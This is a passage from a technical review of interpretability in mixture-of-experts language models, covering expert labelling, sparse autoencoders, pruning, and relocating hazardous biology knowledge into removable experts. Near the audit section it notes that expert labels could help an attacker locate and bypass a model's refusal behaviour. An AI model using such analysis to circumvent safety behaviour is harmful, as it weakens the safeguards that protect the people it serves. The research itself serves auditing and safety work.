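Here $D$ is the number of neurons in the expert, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the weights that its neurons give to input coordinate $i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By itself, this rule would favour an expert that did nothing, and only the training to predict text pushes the router towards useful experts.

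They tested the design on models trained to predict chess moves, where the position on the board gives a known answer. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the position, averaged over properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
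| MoE with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE with ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both) | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, simpler version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, other version | 0.283 | 0.482 |

Ordinary routing accounts for nearly all of the gain in coverage, and ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction. The MoE models also had four times as many neurons per layer as the dense one, so they had more candidates for the best detector. In a preliminary experiment, a dense layer with twice as many neurons as the one in the table scored 0.53 on coverage. If the two sets of scores are comparable, widening a dense layer can raise coverage more than routing does.

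Monet scored below the dense model on the chess test. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts cannot specialise independently because the router combines separate scores for their parts. Monet's lower score is compatible with the results of removing experts for programming languages, because the chess test examines individual activations and the removal test examines large groups of experts.

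MoE-X makes neurons easier to interpret, but that doesn't give each expert one job. Each layer has only eight experts and uses two for each token, so the average expert processes a quarter of the tokens. The evidence about whole experts is a two-dimensional plot of their weights, in which the neurons of four of the eight experts form visible clusters.

### A separate coordinate for each expert

In the designs above, experts can still write over one another in the residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prevent this within a layer. Each of their 768 experts reads the whole token vector but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates. The router selects 38 experts per token, and the other experts' coordinates receive nothing from that layer. Later layers can still mix the coordinates.

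Mankash and colleagues had a language model describe each coordinate from the 20 passages where it was most active and score the description on the next 20. They also scored a description borrowed from another coordinate, which guards against labels so broad that they fit anything. If $r$ is the score of the coordinate's own description and $q$ the score of the borrowed one, specificity is

$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

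The new design scored 0.523, compared with 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard MoE model. A coordinate belongs to one expert only in the new design. The standard model's low score therefore shows that its experts' combined output is hard to interpret coordinate by coordinate, not that the individual experts are incoherent.

In one case study, Mankash and colleagues took the values of seven coordinates from the prompt "A right angle is 90" and added them to a run on "A rectangle has four", which changed the predicted next word from "sides" to "degrees". The seven values together are enough to produce "degrees", but the result doesn't show that any one expert is responsible.

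### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

Another approach gives new experts a job in an already trained model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, want to let developers delete hazardous knowledge before releasing a model's weights. In each layer, they find the eight experts whose use rises most on hazardous text compared with general text. They add copies of these experts and scale down the originals.

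They then train the model on both kinds of text. General text updates only the original experts and cannot run through the new ones. Hazardous text never updates the original experts. The router learns from both kinds of text, and added penalties push hazardous text towards the new experts and general text away from them. After training, the developer deletes the new experts.

The table shows the effect on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's knowledge of biological hazards. The hazard test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. MMLU measures general knowledge.

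| Version of the model | Hazard test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After relocation, new experts present | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| After relocation, new experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| After a further cleanup, new experts present | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| After a further cleanup, new experts removed | 32.4% | 77.2% |

Before the cleanup, removing the new experts lowered the model's score on the hazard test by 18.9 points, only a third of its margin above chance. The cleanup trains the remaining experts in three early layers to produce uninformative output on hazardous text. Removing the new experts after the cleanup lowered the score by 48.4 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the knowledge, since adding them back restores the score. But the new experts may also let hazardous text bypass the experts damaged by the cleanup, so the 18.9-point drop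 is the better measure of how well the relocation worked.

They ran a control on a different model, Intern-S2. Removing the new experts lowered its score on the hazard test from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9% on average. MMLU fell by about one point in both cases. So removing that many experts does not by itself explain the drop on the hazard test. But the comparison is uneven, because the new experts received most of the routing weight on hazardous biology text and the random experts received very little.

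The new experts also hold more than hazardous knowledge, and their job is closer to biology in general. Without them, the final version of Qwen3.5 scored 66.9% on ordinary biology and health questions, down from 86.9% in the original, while accuracy on other subjects fell by only 2.7 points.

In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, Jin and colleagues kept the new experts' weights fixed during relocation. These experts remained near-copies of ordinary ones, and their role changed because the router and the original experts changed. An expert can therefore come to serve mainly one kind of text without any change to its own neurons.

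In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) divide a pretrained model's layers into four broad modules, named after human brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first train each module on a small set of examples assigned to it, then the router, and finally the whole model on general instructions. Removing a module substantially lowers scores on benchmarks that depend on its domain. The early training gives each module a recognisable role, but all of logic or all of language is too broad to be one narrow job.

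### What the designs cost

| Design | Compared with | Quality | Computation or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron experts with cosine routing | Same design with a linear router | Perplexity 33.9 instead of 32.8 | 76–84 million parameters in both |
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | Dense model | Average benchmark score 47.8% instead of 48.4% | 8% more computation |
| MoE-X, small and medium | Ordinary MoE | Perplexity 19.4 instead of 18.4 (small), 14.8 instead of 15.4 (medium) | Same number of experts per token |
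| One coordinate per expert | Standard MoE | Loss 2.42 instead of 2.22 | 3% less computation |
| Removable experts, Qwen3.5 | Original model | MMLU 80.4% instead of 82.4% before removal | 3% more experts, plus further training |

Most of the losses look small, depending on the comparison. Monet nearly matches a dense model of about the same total size, but it computes all of its shared parts for every token, so it gives up the main advantage of MoE, which is adding parameters without adding much computation. The design with one coordinate per expert beats a dense model by 0.035 nats, while a standard MoE model beats the same dense model by 0.232, so restricting where experts write gives up about 85% of the gain from routing. MoE-X comes closest to avoiding a penalty, but it does the least to make whole experts coherent.

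### Why these results don't carry over to ordinary models

These models show that training can give experts, or groups of experts, describable roles that survive removal tests. They provide no evidence that experts in OLMoE or Qwen3 have such roles, because the designs could succeed whether or not ordinary experts are coherent. Ordinary models lack the features that produced these roles, such as hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, private output coordinates, or rules about which text may train which expert.

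The need for special designs isn't evidence against ordinary experts either. Tests that researchers applied to both specially designed and ordinary models are more relevant. Park and colleagues looked for OLMoE experts that were at least twice as likely to run on one exam subject as on any other, and found none. Like the findings of Lasy and colleagues, this is evidence against the claim that each expert covers one subject, but not against the claim that each performs one operation.

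## What expert-level analysis offers for understanding large models

Ten-word labels for all 1,024 experts in OLMoE would total about 10,000 words, which a person could read in an hour. Labels for the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B would total about 61,000 words, the length of a short novel. Herbst and colleagues' method can produce such a list without training a new network. How coherent the experts need to be depends on how the list will be used.

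### Cost compared with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders describe a model in much more detail than expert-level analysis does, but they require much more compute and storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to build Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that complete sets of this kind still take more resources than simpler methods such as probing.

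The compute needed to train autoencoders matters less once someone has released trained ones. Alibaba's Qwen team did this with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which includes publicly downloadable autoencoders for all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Using the experts as a starting point is another option, and it takes less compute. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) trains a small separate dictionary of features for each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model from Google.

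The table compares these methods. The parameter counts follow from the number of features and the length of the vectors they describe.

| Description | Layers covered | Units to describe | Extra parameters to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 6,144 | None |
| *Qwen-Scope*, narrower version | 48 | 1.6 million | 6.4 billion |
| *Qwen-Scope*, wider version | 48 | 6.3 million | 26 billion |
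| *SAE Interprets MoE* | 3 | 3.1 million | 13 billion |
| Bistras and Johnson | 1 | 65,536 | 0.4 billion |

The wider version of *Qwen-Scope* has almost as many parameters as the model it describes. Extending the autoencoders in *SAE Interprets MoE* to all 48 layers would take about 206 billion parameters, roughly seven times as many as the model has. Describing the features also takes a lot of compute. For a single layer, the researchers had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features for each of the 128 experts, or up to 256,000 in total, whereas labelling the experts directly takes 128 descriptions.

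### How well autoencoders work on MoE layers

*SAE Interprets MoE* connects the two approaches by tracing features back to experts. The researchers trained autoencoders on the summed output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The strength of an active feature $i$ splits exactly into a constant and one contribution from each selected expert:

$$f_i = b_i + \sum_j g_j\; w_i \cdot E_j(x)$$

$w_i$ is the direction the autoencoder reads for that feature. An expert "dominates" a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the feature's positive contributions, averaged over a large body of text. Depending on the layer, 57–62% of features had one dominant expert, 23–36% had two, and 4–14% had none.

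Features are therefore spread unevenly over the experts, but some concentration would occur by chance, because eight experts will contribute unequally to any direction. The study has no baseline of random directions to show how much.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label every expert in layer 30 using words that recurred in the descriptions of its features. Some experts looked coherent. For the expert labelled "Java and Android programming", 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from other experts. For an expert in arithmetic and polynomials, the figures were 59.1% and 6.7%. The study reports these figures for only four experts.

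Other experts combined subjects with no obvious connection. At least a dozen of the 128 labels show this, including "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". More experts may be mixed, because the instructions limited labels to nine words and told GPT-5.5 to drop minor themes that didn't fit. Herbst and colleagues asked for a single hypothesis per expert, which would tend to hide such mixtures.

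All of these labels depend on an autoencoder that left 25.1% of the variation in layer 30's output unexplained. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reviews known faults in autoencoder features. An autoencoder may split one concept over several features, or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one. In some tests, features from models with random weights score about as well as those from trained models. In one comparison of ways to steer a dense Llama model towards a chosen language, directions computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and those computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

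The features can still be useful. In a case study in *Qwen-Scope*, suppressing one Chinese-language feature stopped a Qwen3 model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. A few features also detected toxic English text with an F1 score above 0.90, but that test used two dense models, so it isn't evidence about the autoencoders for MoE models.

Experts have an advantage over autoencoder features because they are parts of the model itself, so removing one removes exactly what it computed. Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

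Bistras and Johnson's results suggest that knowing which expert ran makes its output easier to describe. They gave each expert a dictionary of 512 features and allowed at most four to be active at a time. The features explained 51.8% of the variation in the experts' weighted outputs, compared with 38.7% when they reshuffled the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every passage. Part of the gain is geometric, since each expert can write in at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions. A version that predicted each expert's output from the token vector explained 43.2%. Training lasted only ten million tokens, and they did not test whether people can interpret the features.

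### What a list of labels leaves out

A list of experts omits attention, which is half of the updates in a transformer. The label of OLMoE's bracket-closing expert describes what the expert writes, but information about an earlier opening bracket can reach the expert only through attention. McDougall and colleagues also train autoencoders on attention outputs, which covers this step.

When a model has shared experts, the list usually omits them too. Bistras and Johnson left out the shared expert in the Gemma 4 layer they studied. The argument that routing gives experts a coherent family of inputs doesn't apply to shared experts, because they bypass the router.

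The list also leaves out how experts combine. In a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, so an analyst who knew every expert's exact output could do the same for any combination, but labels don't include the size of each effect.

Correct labels for a layer's experts may not be enough to predict which token the layer favours. Suppose an expert that closes LaTeX braces adds 1.5 to the score of `}}`, and an expert that closes parentheses adds 1.8 to the score of `)`. A third expert, whose label concerns formulas in general, lowers the score of `)` by 0.6. With all three running, `}}` leads by 0.3, but removing the third puts `)` ahead by 0.3, even though the labels are correct in both cases.

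Later layers also don't respond in proportion to the experts' combined output, and a small change in that output can alter which experts they select. The effect of removing two experts together can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### Describing a model for an audit

An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help with cyberattacks can use expert labels to decide where to look. *SAE Interprets MoE* labels one expert in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B "cybersecurity and safety risk management" and another "refusal constructions and safety request framing". For this purpose, a label only has to be right about one of the things an expert does.

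To conclude that a model lacks an ability, an auditor would need labels that list every important job of every expert, and would still have to rule out abilities that arise from attention or from combinations of experts. Current labels are far too short to list every important job. The average expert in layer 30 dominates about 9,000 features, and its label has at most nine words. For the arithmetic expert, 41% of the sampled features fell outside its label's theme, although some may concern closely related mathematics.

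Herbst and colleagues warn against trusting labels too much, because a short description "can hide important context", such as dependence on the prompt, quirks of the dataset or interactions between experts. They recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by removing experts and testing unfamiliar kinds of text. They also advise against using interpretability alone as a guarantee of safety. The same tools could help an attacker find and bypass a model's safety behaviour, for example by starting with an expert whose label mentions refusals.

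### Cutting a model down to translation

Pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a model, requires far less coherence. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) tried to make a smaller model that could still translate. They worked mainly with gpt-oss-20b, whose experts hold more than 90% of its parameters. They ran the model on translation tasks, averaged the routing weight each expert received, and deleted the experts with the lowest averages. They kept more experts in the layers where routing differed most between English and the other language. These layers tend to be near the beginning and end of the model.

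The table gives translation quality without retraining, averaged over German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic in both directions. The scores come from xCOMET, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1. Only the first method varies the number of experts removed per layer.

| Experts removed | By routing weight, varied by layer | By routing weight | By routing weight and output size | At random |
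|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 25% | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.872 | 0.715 |
| 50% | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.801 | 0.377 |
| 62.5% | 0.818 | 0.774 | 0.626 | 0.078 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| 87.5% | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Removing half of the experts caused little loss. With fewer than that, the models often produced malformed answers or endless loops, though the translations they completed could still be good. Fine-tuning on 10,000 translations written by the original model repaired much of this damage. On a test that included Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, a model without 75% of its experts scored 0.902, compared with 0.942 for the original. A model without 87.5% scored 0.871. It had only four experts left per layer, the number that gpt-oss-20b runs for each token, so all of them ran every time. This made it in effect a dense model in which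 the router only varied how much each expert contributed.

None of this requires each expert to have only one job. Suppose translation depends on 12 narrow operations in a layer of 32 experts. If each operation belongs to a single expert, translation needs at most 12 experts, and at least 20 can be removed. This holds even if each of the 12 also handles tax law, chess and dozens of other subjects. Pruning works as long as many experts play no part in the target ability.

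Martin and colleagues also tested only translation, so the pruned model may have kept many other abilities and may not be a specialist in the strict sense. They found that removing the experts with the highest routing weights did more damage than removing random ones, so translation depends on the retained group. They did not test whether it depends on each expert in that group.

Their success is compatible with the pruning audit by Engmann and colleagues, in which routing statistics did not reliably predict the damage from removing an expert. The audit compared experts running on the same token of general text, whereas Martin and colleagues mostly had to identify experts seldom used in translation, which is much easier.

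One comparison by Martin and colleagues bears on how Herbst and colleagues choose examples for their labels. For pruning experts in gpt-oss-20b, ranking them by routing weight alone worked better than a measure that also included the size of their outputs. Martin and colleagues suggest that translation relies on "workhorse" experts, which make small but frequent contributions. Labels based on an expert's largest outputs could easily miss these contributions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, the measure with output size did better at high levels of pruning, where all methods had already lost much of the original quality.

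### Predicting the side effects of an edit

Predicting the side effects of editing an expert requires the most coherence. If a developer removes the expert for "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" to weaken the model's programming ability, its advice about exercise may get worse too. A developer whose label mentioned only algorithms would not expect this. Even an accurate label can be too narrow. Jin and colleagues trained experts to hold hazardous knowledge, and those experts turned out to hold much of the model's ordinary biology knowledge as well.

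A list of the features an expert dominates could give more specific predictions. *SAE Interprets MoE* proposes that removing or editing an expert should mainly affect those features, but does not test this. The paper's figures suggest two complications. Depending on the layer, 41–54% of the features an average expert dominates also have another dominant expert, which may keep them partly active. An expert can also supply up to a fifth of a feature's contributions without counting as dominant, so removing it could slightly weaken many features it does not dominate, and these small changes might add up.

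A researcher could easily test this proposal by listing the features that the Java expert dominates, then removing the expert and measuring which features weaken on new text. They could then check whether the model gets worse at Java but not at Python or French. Comparing predictions based on the features with predictions based on the expert's short label would show how much the extra detail improves the predictions.

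### Whether sparser routing will make models transparent

Herbst and colleagues expect experts to become easier to understand as developers build models with more experts and run a smaller share of them. If the link between sparse routing and interpretability continues to hold, they write, the next generation of models "may be inherently transparent by design". Analysts might then not need to train separate networks to interpret these models.

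The evidence for this link is weak, because the few models compared also differ in other ways and the probing method favoured those with more experts. Although Qwen3-30B-A3B was the sparsest of these models, *SAE Interprets MoE* found experts in it that combine programming with Star Wars or fitness.

Moderately sparser routing seems unlikely to remove such mixtures. The autoencoder for layer 30 has 8,192 features for every expert. The researchers chose that number in advance, but even a tenth as many would leave more than 800 features per expert, and then doubling the number of experts would still leave more than 400.

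Adding experts also makes their combinations harder to study. Going from 128 to 256 experts while still running eight would halve the share of experts that run and multiply the number of possible combinations by about 287. It would not make attention any easier to interpret.

A developer could test the prediction by training several models on the same data, with the same number and size of experts, and varying only how many run for each token. If the prediction is right, an expert's label should be a better guide to the effect of removing that expert in the models that run fewer experts per token.
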